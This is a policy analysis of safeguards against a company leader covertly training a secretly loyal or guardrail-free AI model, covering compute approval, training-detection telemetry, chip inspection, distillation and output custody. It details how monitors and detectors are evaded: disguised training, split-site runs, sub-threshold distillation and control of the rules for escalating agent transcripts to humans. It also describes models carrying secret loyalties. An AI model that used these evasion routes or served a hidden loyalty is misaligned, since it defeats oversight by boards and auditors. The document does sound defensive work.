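The OpenAI employees who signed the 2023 letter had mixed reasons. OpenAI was arranging for investors to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) judged that the deal was almost certain to fail unless Altman came back. Wccftech reports that some employees felt pressure to sign, that Microsoft's job offer was only verbal, and that one employee thought nobody wanted to work at Microsoft. In the letter, as quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman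 and resigns*, the signatories wrote only that they "may choose to" leave. The 747 signatures are therefore strong evidence that staff wanted Altman back, or at least wanted the company to survive, but weaker evidence of how many would have left.

The board had also told the staff very little about why it had acted. If employees saw proof that a chief executive was building a private model to seize power, many might refuse to help, even if refusing hurt them. But a leader could keep that proof from them by giving a false business reason, or could act openly and offer a respectable-sounding justification, such as national security or competition with a rival.

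People also watch what their colleagues do. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson summarised an argument about military coups from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Most soldiers want to be on the winning side and avoid bloodshed, so a plotter tries to convince them that the others have already agreed. One tactic is to gather the senior officers, announce that everyone supports the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each officer takes the others' silence as agreement, even if most of them privately oppose it. Engineers who doubt a project may also stay silent because everyone else seems comfortable with it, although an AI company is not an army and the 2023 dispute was not a coup. A confidential way to report concerns would help, as long as the reports go to someone the chief executive can't dismiss.

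Employees sometimes speak out. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, publicly accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). His departure drew wide attention, but he was protesting against something the whole industry was doing in public, so his case is weak evidence of whether an employee would know about a confidential project or reveal it.

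### How many people the work needs

The chance that someone reports a project depends partly on how many people know about it. If each person who understands what is happening independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in any month, the chance that at least one of them reports it within three months is about 60 per cent with thirty people and about 9 per cent with three. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and colleagues influence each other, so the true chance with thirty people could be much lower, or higher if one person's report encourages others to come forward.

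AI could reduce the number of people involved by doing the work of engineers who might refuse, and by letting the leader choose the few remaining humans for their loyalty. Forethought describes a scenario in which a company trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want the system to refuse unethical orders, but the managers argue that this would harm productivity, so the company trains it to refuse only illegal ones. The company could make this decision without anyone planning a coup. The system will then carry out unethical but legal orders, which in the scenario include building a secret loyalty into the next model.

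Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how far this replacement has gone. It used a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to AI working with no human in the loop. Anthropic says AI "leads" the work at the second-highest level, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. None of the work measured reached the highest level. Anthropic produced these figures itself from internal messages and documents.

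They show how quickly Anthropic has handed work to Claude, but not whether fewer people are involved. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks and a human supervises each one, as many people may know about a project as before. A leader who wants to keep a project secret benefits when one trusted person can supervise what used to be a whole team's work.

OpenAI's results also suggest that it is still hard to do without people. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had found that more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention. This is again a company's account of its own systems, and it covers only tasks that succeeded.

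Kirgis and colleagues ran an outside test, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

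But a leader who wants to repeat a successful training run doesn't need to answer open research questions well. Repeating a run is mostly engineering, which the agents managed. Tests of original research may therefore underestimate how much AI could help a leader retrain a model. Still, AI may not yet be able to replace the engineers who know how to rescue a failing run.

The newest evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI use, though it considered that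 number very uncertain. Staff told METR that research still advanced mainly through people working with AI's help, and that fully autonomous contributions seemed likely to become more important soon.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. If the employees were even partly right, though, a small loyal group could do a good deal more than one of the same size could a few years ago.

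METR's study is more independent than the companies' own reports, but outsiders can't check it fully because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, took out most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, so for now a leader who wants a frontier model probably still needs some expert engineers.

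Faster work would also leave less time for discovery. If the chance of discovery were 20 per cent a month, using AI to halve a three-month project would reduce the overall chance from 49 to 28 per cent. METR's figure doesn't imply a saving that large, because it measures how fast models improve. A large training run would also still take weeks or months, whether people or AI wrote the code, though the preparation before it is easier to speed up.

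AI agents leave records even when they replace human witnesses. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and that a monitoring system checked every action before the agent carried it out. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reached a human each week. If the leadership controls the rules for escalation, it can keep a project from reaching human review, and the records will be useful only to an investigator who already knows where to look.

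Code review raises a similar problem. The Decoder describes a future sketched by Anthropic in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000, and notes that human code review had already become Anthropic's new bottleneck. A company under commercial pressure will want to remove that bottleneck by letting AI do the reviewing. But it would then lose one of the people most likely to notice something wrong, because a human reviewer reads what a colleague has written and may ask why they wrote it.

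A lock on weights can help here, because if custodians hold every model without guardrails, the leader's AI workforce has to consist of official models with their refusals and monitoring in place. Forethought recommends that AI systems used for research refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around security. A model trained this way might decline to work on the leader's project, or someone reading its logs might learn what the leader asked for. This protection is weakest for an ordinary training run, because the instructions for preparing data and fixing code look much the same whatever the leader plans to do with the finished model.

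## Control over compute

A leader who retrains or distills a model needs chips to do so, and more chips to run the result. Custody of weights doesn't restrict access to these chips. Extending custody to compute is the most obvious way to close that gap, because compute has physical properties that make it easier to control than any other input to a model.

### Why start with compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect the training. The owner of a chip can keep other people from using it. Chips and the operations they perform are easy to count. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

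Anyone with access to weights, code or data can copy them, and the originals stay in place, so nobody misses them. Compute is different because a chip running one job is unavailable for another. If a leader diverts 20,000 chips to a private run, the company's other projects lose those chips, and the researchers waiting for them may ask where they went.

Counting chips shows how much computing a company does but not what the computing is for. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in code and data. Someone who knows only that a run will occupy 200,000 chips for ten weeks can't tell whether it will produce a secretly loyal model. To find out, they would have to check the training data and code.

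### Reporting, approval and enforcement

The weakest form of compute custody requires the company to report large runs afterwards to someone outside the leadership. A stronger form requires that person's approval before a run starts. In the strongest, a data-centre operator or the chips block any large run that lacks approval. The earlier example, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 200,000 chips for 72 days, shows how these would work.

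Under a reporting rule, the training team can start a run without outside approval. The scheduling software, which assigns chips to jobs, records how many chips the run uses and for how long. After the run, the company sends an outside auditor the total compute, the dates and the stated purpose, and the auditor compares them with electricity use and invoices. Monthly reports would work better, because the model already exists by the time a final report arrives, whereas the first monthly report would arrive with more than half of the run still to go.

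Most existing law is closest to this version. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the main examples, none of which requires a company to get permission before starting a training run. From October 2023 to January 2025, an American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a California law requires incident reports and other disclosures from developers who train with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

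Under an approval system, the team applies before the run, stating its purpose, the starting checkpoint, the sites, the dates, a ceiling on compute and where the finished weights will go. The run begins once enough approvers consent. If it reaches the ceiling, the team stops or applies again. At the end, the approvers compare the recorded compute with the approved ceiling, and the weights pass to their custodians. A chief executive could still order staff to start without approval, but the staff would have a clear rule to cite, and a plausible business reason would no longer excuse the run.

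With technical enforcement, the application is the same, but an order from the chief executive isn't enough to start the run. The data-centre operator's software releases the 200,000 chips only after it receives the approvals, and takes them back when the run reaches its ceiling. Sastry and colleagues also describe chips that start work only when every approver has signed the job cryptographically, and chips with a digital licence that expires unless a regulator renews it. The permission lapses when the approved run ends, and the chips cannot run another large job without new permission.

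Sastry and colleagues compare shared control over training to nuclear weapon locks that take more than one authorised person to open. They call the chip-based methods highly speculative, because nobody has shown that they are feasible or hard to defeat.

### What approval would cost

Requiring approval can slow research. A two-week wait before a 72-day run would add about a fifth to the time it takes, but companies plan runs of this size long in advance, so the review could take place during the preparations. Requiring approval for experiments would slow research more, because experiments use much of a company's research compute and researchers often choose the next one after seeing the result of the last. This is a reason to set the approval threshold high enough to exempt nearly all experiments.

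Approvers also need information that companies guard closely. According to Sastry and colleagues, some details of a training run may be known to only a few people inside the company, and rivals could learn from a leak how much they would have to invest to match a model. Approvers could work from the compute total, the starting checkpoint and the purpose without seeing the training recipe, but they are easier to mislead when they know less. Sastry and colleagues suggest research into zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Nobody has yet built such proofs for frontier training runs.

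The most serious objection is that approval moves power from the leadership to the approvers. If every approver must sign, each one can block the company's next model and demand something in return. Forethought counts heads of state among the most likely plotters, and one who controlled an official with a veto could demand a secret loyalty in exchange for consent. A 3-of-5 rule, like the one for weights, removes the individual veto, as long as no government or executive controls three of the five. Approvers could also be required to give written reasons and decide by a deadline, so that they couldn't stop a project by doing nothing.

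### Telling training apart from serving users

A company's chips are busy all day, many of them answering customers. If the leadership controls the scheduling records, an auditor needs an independent way to tell which chips are training a model. Training differs from running the same model in two ways that help the auditor. It takes about three times as much computation per token. Also, in a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, so their power use rises and falls about once a second.

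Researchers have used these differences to recognise training from measurements taken at three distances from the chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports 97 per cent accuracy in distinguishing between training, running a model and non-AI work from the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip. The researchers recorded 930 samples of five seconds each.

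*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a program that detects training from readings Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, power and memory use. The program was 98.2 per cent accurate across nine chip models. Accuracy dropped to between 43 and 87 per cent against unfamiliar disguises designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the program. The tests used at most eight chips at a time. The method also depends on the readings being genuine, and whoever controls a machine's software could forge them unless the chip had protections that don't yet exist.

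A power meter on the cable that feeds a data centre could detect training without relying on the operator's software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a false alarm in 1 per cent of recordings that contained no large training run. At that rate a meter would give about three false alarms a day, so they also combined a whole day's recordings into one test. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings, but the day-long test still detected 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In a small real experiment, that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to train a model equally well.

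These results are encouraging for pretraining, but the meter identifies training only by its regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a harmless job, such as running a model on a large batch of test questions, may have a similar rhythm.

Reinforcement learning causes the opposite problem, because much of it consists of running the model. By the rules of thumb used earlier, writing a token takes two operations per weight and learning from it takes six. If a chip does 10¹⁴ useful operations per second when writing and 4 × 10¹⁴ when learning, writing takes up 57 per cent of the chip time. If the developer trains on only one attempt in four, the share rises to 84 per cent. The true share depends on the model and the task, but for most of that time the chips could look much as they do when serving customers. A teacher model that writes answers for a student model is doing the same thing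 it does for customers. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the line between training and running a model may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation.

### Shavit's scheme for checking chips

Shavit proposed a way to identify which training run took place. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a copy of whatever part of the model is in the chip's memory, along with a hash, a short fingerprint almost certainly unique to that data. The developer must keep a transcript of every run, with its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints. Inspectors pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored fingerprints. The developer must then produce a transcript that accounts for each fingerprint. Inspectors test whether the training described in the transcript would have produced the saved weights, and check the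 transcript for rule violations.

Inspectors need to examine surprisingly few chips to find a large run. Suppose a fraction q of the company's chips took part, and each of those holds a fingerprint from the run with probability r. In a simplified version of Shavit's formula, the chance that a random sample of n chips exposes the run is

1 − (1 − qr)ⁿ

Shavit assumes that a chip saves one copy every ten days on average, which makes r about 95 per cent for a chip used in a training run for a month. If a leader used a tenth of the company's chips for that month, inspectors would have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the run by examining a sample of 24 chips. To have the same chance of detecting an overnight distillation run on a hundred chips, inspectors at a company with 1.74 million chips would have to examine roughly 900,000 of them.

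The scheme is only a design, and Shavit acknowledges its open problems. Some chips would have to be exempt, because chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and there was no simple way to separate it from AI training. Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, but this usually leaves damage that an inspector could find. Repeating a run to check a transcript is expensive and may not give exactly the same numbers. If a company also locks its weights, the custodians would have to lock the saved copies and transcripts too, because these contain weights and Shavit's design has the developer store them.

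### When the leadership owns or rents the chips

Most of this work is about governments checking companies or other governments. Shavit's inspectors have to assume that everyone in the organisation might help deceive them. A company's custodians are in a better position, because most of the people who run its data centres have no part in the leader's plan. Ordinary scheduling logs are useful evidence if they go straight to the custodians. But a chief executive can dismiss the staff who keep those logs, or order them to change the software, whereas a company under government inspection can't do that to the inspectors.

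Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a customer who rents chips from an operator who controls the machines and all their software. OpenAI rents chips from Microsoft, and Anthropic from Amazon. If Anthropic's board and Amazon agreed on a limit, Anthropic's chief executive couldn't remove it by giving orders to Anthropic's engineers. But a cloud provider earns money when its customers use more chips, so Sastry and colleagues would have someone else make the decisions and the provider only enforce them. The provider may also take the leader's side, as Microsoft did in November 2023. The contract would therefore have to specify whose instructions the provider follows if the board and the chief executive disagree.

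Google owns many of its data centres and designs many of its own AI chips, so its leaders have authority over both the operator and the chip designer. Shavit warns that a chipmaker could help a developer disable the logging. In that case, a power meter outside the building is more trustworthy than anything inside it, as long as the custodians have the right to install and inspect the meter.

Special hardware could both protect the weights and restrict the chips. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store a model and run it entirely inside a sealed boundary. The device would run models but not train them. If a company served its customers on such devices, a leader would have fewer general-purpose chips to divert, but could still divert those used for research, which make up about half of the company's compute.

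The module is probably several years from production, and its designers also have to decide who creates and holds its keys. In confidential computing, the nearest equivalent now on sale, the chipmaker does so by default. Confidential computing runs a program in an isolated part of a processor, keeps the machine's administrators from reading the data, and can prove to outsiders which program is running. So far, companies have used it mainly to run models rather than to train them.

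| Measure | State in late 2026 | Main weakness against a company's own leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duties above a compute threshold | In force in the EU and California | No consent needed before a run |
| Limits set by a cloud provider | Providers already use similar software | The provider wants to keep its customer |
| Confidential computing | On sale | Doesn't limit how much compute a job uses |
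| Recognising training from power or chip readings | Works in experiments and simulations | Reinforcement learning can look like ordinary use |
| Chip records and inspections | Design with open problems | Leaders may control the chip's software |
| Chips that run only approved jobs | Speculative | Whoever holds the keys gains power |
| Secure weight module | Probably several years away | Doesn't stop distillation |

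A company could introduce reporting and approval requirements now, and enforce them through a cloud provider if it rents its chips. No one can yet enforce them through the chips themselves.

### What a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would catch

If a company adopted the European figure and required approval for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, some of the examples from earlier sections would need approval and others would not.

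| Route to a substitute | Compute in FLOP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining of a frontier model | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50 times as much |
| Last tenth of that run, from an overlooked checkpoint | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 times as much |
| Distillation into a large student | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | about an eighth |
| Post-training like that of DeepSeek's R1 | at most 1.8 × 10²³ | about a fiftieth |
| Distillation into a small student | 1.5 × 10²¹ | about 1/6,700 |

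The R1 figure assumes that its chips worked as efficiently as they did in pretraining, so it is probably too high.

Full retraining crosses the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold early. The run reaches it after about 35 hours on 200,000 chips, and within 15 days on 20,000 chips, when nearly two years of work remain. But both distillation runs stay below the threshold, the small one by almost four orders of magnitude. A run that starts from a checkpoint saved in the last day and a half of pretraining also stays below it, so the weight custodians have to lock those checkpoints.

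A lower threshold would cover some of these runs. MIRI has proposed an international agreement that, in Rahman's summary, would ban pretraining above 10²⁴ FLOP and fine-tuning above 10²³. The fine-tuning limit would cover the larger distillation run and perhaps one like R1's, but the small distillation run would still be below the limit by a factor of nearly seventy. A limit low enough to cover that run isn't practical, because all the chips OpenAI was estimated to have in December 2025, working at the rate assumed earlier, could do the run's computing in about two seconds.

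Nobody can review jobs at that rate. *AI Security Priorities* describes a similar problem, in which people who get too many requests from AI agents start to approve them without looking. It also warns against leaving the review to other AI agents, because models trained on similar data tend to miss the same things. Approvers could instead give each research team a monthly budget and look closely only at teams that exceed it. A leader could still hide a small distillation run within a budget, but not many of them.

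A fixed threshold also becomes less effective each year as training methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, matching a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take less than 10²⁵ FLOP in about three and a half years. If it falls tenfold a year, that will happen in about 20 months. Sastry and colleagues accept that this makes any given level of ability harder to control, but they expect the most capable models to keep needing the most compute. A fixed threshold would therefore still cover attempts to stay ahead of everyone else, but a leader who wanted only today's abilities could eventually train without approval.

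Distillation uses too little compute to reach the threshold for approval, but the threshold still limits what distillation can achieve, because a leader who wanted a better base model for the student would need approval to pretrain one.

### Runs split across sites or moved elsewhere

A rule that counts compute at each site can miss a training run spread over several sites. Chips in a normal run constantly exchange results over very fast connections, so companies put the chips in one building. Newer methods need much less communication, and Rahman built a simulator to estimate what someone could train with these methods over ordinary internet connections.

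The simulated developer keeps every site below the equivalent of 16 H100s, the limit above which MIRI's proposed agreement would require registration. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP within two years takes 34 sites and about $31 million of hardware, roughly three times the cost of doing the work in one place. Reaching 10²⁶ takes thousands of sites and $3.8 billion, because efficiency falls as the number of sites grows. These figures are extrapolations, since the largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and Rahman considers the exact figures above 10²⁶ very uncertain.

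A company's leaders already direct large data centres, so they would be more likely to retrain a frontier model by spreading the run over sites the company openly operates than by using thousands of secret ones. Approvers can deal with this by adding up compute across the whole company and treating any run that continues from an earlier one as part of the same project.

Secret sites also need people to set up and maintain them. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that the operators of a network of tens of thousands of sites could never be sure that every technician would stay silent. That argument is persuasive at that scale but much less so for the 34 sites in Rahman's cheaper example. Rahman recommends limiting the total memory of unregistered chips as well as their speed. A secret network would then need about five times as many sites,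 and the cost of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would rise by about half. A register of who owns each chip, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice would make discovery more likely.

Renting chips from another provider is simpler, and cheap for distillation. At the rent of $2 an hour used earlier, the small distillation run would cost about $2,000 and the larger one about $1.7 million. Many chief executives could pay either bill themselves. A full retraining run would cost about $700 million and need a provider with 200,000 chips to spare, so the provider would certainly notice that the customer was unusual. Custody inside one company can't cover chips rented elsewhere. A law could require cloud providers to identify large customers and report what they use, but it would not cover small customers. The leader would still have to get the company's data, code or model outputs to the rented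 machines.

### Limiting the compute for running a substitute

How much work a substitute model can do depends on the chips available to run it. Sastry and colleagues suggest that shared approval could cover large jobs that run models as well as those that train them. Suppose a model uses 200 billion weights for each token, which takes 4 × 10¹¹ operations, and a chip does 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Each chip can then produce 250 tokens per second, enough for five AI agents writing 50 each, so a million agents would need 200,000 chips. If a leader could use no more than 2,000 chips without approval, the substitute could supply about 10,000 agents, far fewer than in Forethought's scenarios.

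A limit like this does little to prevent uses that need little computing. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 each, which would rent one chip for three weeks. Private advice on strategy would need even less computing.

Limiting all computing also makes it less important to tell training from serving. The approvers can count all the chip-hours each project uses, including those used to generate a student's answers during reinforcement learning and a locked teacher's answers for the student. Customer demand changes from hour to hour, so the approvers would have to give the public service a large standing allowance, and a leader might try to hide private work inside it. Custodians could make that harder by requiring the public service's chips to load only models the custodians have approved. Confidential computing could help prove which model each machine was running. A substitute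 model would then have to run on the company's research chips, where it would count against a budget, or on machines outside the company.

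## Control over data, training code, model outputs and new models

A compute budget does not stop a distillation run small enough to fit within it, and an approved run can still produce a model for a leader's private use. Custodians could try to close these gaps by controlling the training data, the code and the locked model's outputs, or by taking custody of every new model as soon as the company makes it.

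### Locking data and code

Custody of data and code would mean encrypting them and letting a training job read them only with the keyholders' consent. This would hinder retraining, because a leader without that consent would have to assemble the data, the training program and the practice tasks again. It would do little to prevent distillation, because the teacher model's outputs serve as the training data and anyone can download fine-tuning software.

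A lock on data and code would also be weaker than one on chips, because both are easy to copy. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, at roughly four bytes of text each, take up about 59 terabytes, which fits on three large hard disks. The code takes up far less space. Researchers also have to read and change both every day. Someone checking an access log might notice that the whole dataset had been copied, but engineers copy code whenever they work on it, so an improper copy of the code would be hard to spot.

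Engineers also remember much of what they would need to retrain a model. The training data runs to trillions of tokens, too many to memorize, but an engineer could write down in a few pages the architecture, the proportions of the data and the settings that worked. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, gives the example of a foreign adversary that steals a powerful, badly guarded algorithmic secret from a developer and could then train powerful models without taking any of the developer's weights. A company's leaders already have access to such secrets.

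A lock therefore makes most sense for data that is hard to remember and expensive to make again, such as practice tasks for reinforcement learning. It may also make sense for hazardous data. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a company with a highly capable AI agent that lacks secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. The two could be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. If custodians locked the biological data as well as the stronger model, it would be harder for a leader to combine that knowledge with a new model's general ability.

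### Separate teams, reviewed code and reliable records

Controls on how people use the training recipe might help against those who are entitled to know it, whereas secrecy can't do much. Forethought recommends dividing development among different teams, having several people review all code, and restricting who can change the training process or the weights. It also recommends keeping separate human teams in charge of different stages, even after AI could do all the work. A leader who wanted to train a secret loyalty into a model would then have to persuade or deceive more than one team.

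One team could prepare the data and record its hash, a short fingerprint like those in Shavit's scheme. Another team would write the training program, and two reviewers from outside that team would approve each change. The scheduling software would start a run only with the approved program and the recorded data, then send a hash of the finished weights to the custodians. Forethought suggests taking that hash immediately after training and storing it in several safe places, so that people can check later whether anyone has altered the model.

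The company also needs a record of these steps that nobody can change without being detected. A common method is to include in each entry the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes an entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry. To hide the mismatch, they would have to rewrite every later entry as well. The latest hash would then differ from the copy, only a few dozen characters long, that an outside custodian holds.

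Such a record can still contain lies or leave out a run. To look for missing runs, custodians could check that every hour of chip use belongs to a recorded job. They would have to account for nearly all of it, because one per cent of the chips that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI used in December 2025 is about 17,400, almost as many as the 20,000 that a leader diverts in the earlier example.

Custodians can use a fingerprint, or hash, to check that a finished model is intact, because changing even one weight produces a completely different hash. But if the hashes differ, custodians can't tell whether the file is a lightly altered copy of the locked model or an unrelated one. Neither a fingerprint nor a lock can reveal that someone corrupted the model during training.

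Forethought acknowledges that many of these measures could slow work or create legal risks, and that a leader could remove many of them on the way to seizing power. It expects them to be harder to remove if they are efficient and people understand the reasons for them. Engineers already use code review to find ordinary mistakes, so a chief executive who abolished it would have to explain why.

Forethought also proposes a realistic test of the whole system, in which a designated team tries to obtain a guardrail-free model and to insert a secret loyalty. The team should have a chief executive's powers, including authority over the staff who run the safeguards, because a test limited to an ordinary engineer's permissions would miss the main threat.

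### Checking what a model learned from

Forethought wants independent auditors to check models for secret loyalties, with full access to the models' internal workings and the training data. Ideally, the auditors would also see the training code, the code that generated the data, and the commit history, which records every change to the code. Inserting a loyalty may require unusual techniques, and an auditor who can read the data and code has a much better chance of spotting them. If a company refuses to give outsiders full access, Forethought would have an internal team look more deeply than the external auditors. That compromise is weak protection against a chief executive who controls the internal team.

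Auditors also have to know that the data they see is the data the company trained on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes an approach in which the developer gives the auditor the data, the code and a series of checkpoints. The auditor can then repeat the training between two checkpoints and compare the results.

They also devised a test that needs less computation, which relies on a model being unusually good at predicting text it has just trained on. This advantage fades as training continues. If a checkpoint doesn't show it on the data that the developer says came immediately before, the developer's account is probably false. The developer also has to commit in advance to the source of the random numbers used in training, so that it can't choose convenient ones afterwards.

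Repeating parts of a training run works best against large deceptions. Suppose an auditor divides a run into 1,000 equal parts and repeats ten of them at random, which takes 1 per cent of the original compute. If the developer lied about a hundred parts, the auditor has a 65 per cent chance of repeating at least one of them. If the developer lied about only one, the chance is 1 per cent. The test that takes less compute can cover more of the run, but it is better at showing that the model learned from the reported data than at showing that it learned from nothing else, and someone inserting a secret loyalty might need to add only a small amount of data.

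Later research has dealt with some of the practical problems, though only for small models. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so repeating even an honest training run may not give exactly the same result. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh controlled the rounding and obtained identical results on three types of chip for models of up to 117 million parameters.

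*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) describes a way for a developer to prove that it trained a model correctly on a fixed dataset without revealing the data. For a model with 10 million parameters, the proof took about 15 minutes per training step. DeepSeek-V3 has 67,000 times as many parameters, so the method is far from ready for training a frontier model.

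Even a complete and truthful account of the data might not reveal a hidden trait. In the experiments by Cloud and colleagues described earlier, a student model picked up harmful behaviour from lists of numbers that looked innocent. An auditor would have needed to know which model wrote the numbers. Records of AI-written data should therefore name the model that produced it, which would also help custodians control distillation.

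### Custody of the locked model's outputs

Custodians could guard large collections of the locked model's answers as carefully as its weights. They could log bulk use inside the company, require consent before anyone trains a model on the answers, and limit access to the model's output probabilities and full reasoning. These measures obstruct distillation more directly than the other controls in this section.

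Logging new requests would not be enough, because a busy company's ordinary work already produces enough answers to train a model. About 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. If each wrote 50 tokens a second, the rate assumed in the previous section, they would write the 8 billion tokens for the small distillation run in about an hour and a half and the trillion tokens for the larger run in less than eight days. A leader might therefore be able to use transcripts from the past eight days without requesting any new answers.

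Custody would also have to cover stored transcripts. The company can't simply delete them, because security staff need them to investigate incidents and outside auditors may want to see how people used the model. Custodians could let investigators open particular conversations but require several people's consent to export millions of them. They should count requests as well as tokens, so that the limit also covers a teacher model that only grades a student model's work.

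It is better to require consent when someone uses a model's answers for training than when someone requests them. Each dataset could come with a statement of which models wrote its contents and for which project, and the training software could reject datasets without one. If the locked model wrote any of the data, the training run would need the custodians' consent. A leader could have someone falsify the statement, but an auditor could check it against the log of exported transcripts. Searching the dataset for the locked model's answers would be a weaker check, because it would miss reworded text.

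Controlling distillation is difficult mainly because companies routinely distill their own models, and may also use one model's answers to train or grade the next. If custodians had to approve every use, they would delay much harmless work or start approving requests without reading them. A standing permission could cover a project, specifying the teacher, the student, the purpose, the maximum number of tokens and where the student's weights will go. The destination matters most, because if the student enters custody as soon as it exists, its skills stay under the same control as the teacher's.

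Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a compute threshold should include the processing used to generate synthetic training data. Including it in the company's count would not solve the problem. Suppose the teacher for the larger distillation run uses 200 billion weights per token. Generating a trillion tokens would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which raises the total from 1.2 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁴. If the distiller kept only one answer in four, generation would take four times as much compute and the total would be 2.8 × 10²⁴, still less than a third of the European threshold.

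Probabilities and full reasoning need tighter limits than final answers because a student model can learn more from them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes a similar scale of access for outside evaluators. Black-box access covers only a model's outputs, grey-box access adds a limited view of its internal workings, such as the scores from which it calculates probabilities, and white-box access includes the weights and training data. The paper, written with Google's support for the British defence think tank RUSI, lists "capability reconstruction" as a security risk separate from model theft.

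Custodians could use the same scale for a company's own leaders. Most staff would get black-box access by default, and anyone who needed more would give a reason and get the extra access for a limited time. Monitoring software could still read the model's full reasoning to look for dangerous behaviour, as long as nobody could export it in bulk.

OpenAI's experiment with summaries suggests that these limits would weaken a student model but not prevent distillation. Custodians can't also withhold the final answers without making the model useless.

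### New models in custody from the start

Under a more ambitious rule, every new model above a stated level would enter custody when the company created it. The training program would save each checkpoint directly to encrypted storage, and the keyholders would control the key from the start. This would cover models made by retraining or distillation, as long as the leader used the company's own systems. It would also solve the problem of successors, since the next, better model would already be in custody.

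Deciding which models the rule covers is the hard part. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers make models by fine-tuning and combining old ones as well as by training from scratch, so it isn't obvious when a model counts as new. A definition that includes every small adjustment would be unworkable, but a narrower one could miss important changes. The rule could depend on how much compute was used for training, whether the model was derived from a locked one, or how it performs on tests. These criteria would give different results in the following cases.

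| New model | Compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | Made from locked weights | Tests of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy of the locked model | Not covered, if only the new training counts | Covered | Usually covered |
| Small student based on an open-weight model | Not covered | Not covered, unless training on outputs counts | Covered if the tests include its special skill |
| Model trained from scratch with slightly less compute than the threshold | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if it is good enough |

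Suppose an engineer fine-tunes the locked model on 100 million tokens of tax law. If the model uses 200 billion weights for each token, this takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold. The copy still has nearly all the original's abilities, so it should enter custody because it descends from a locked model, however little compute the fine-tuning took. The training program could save it to the same encrypted storage as the original.

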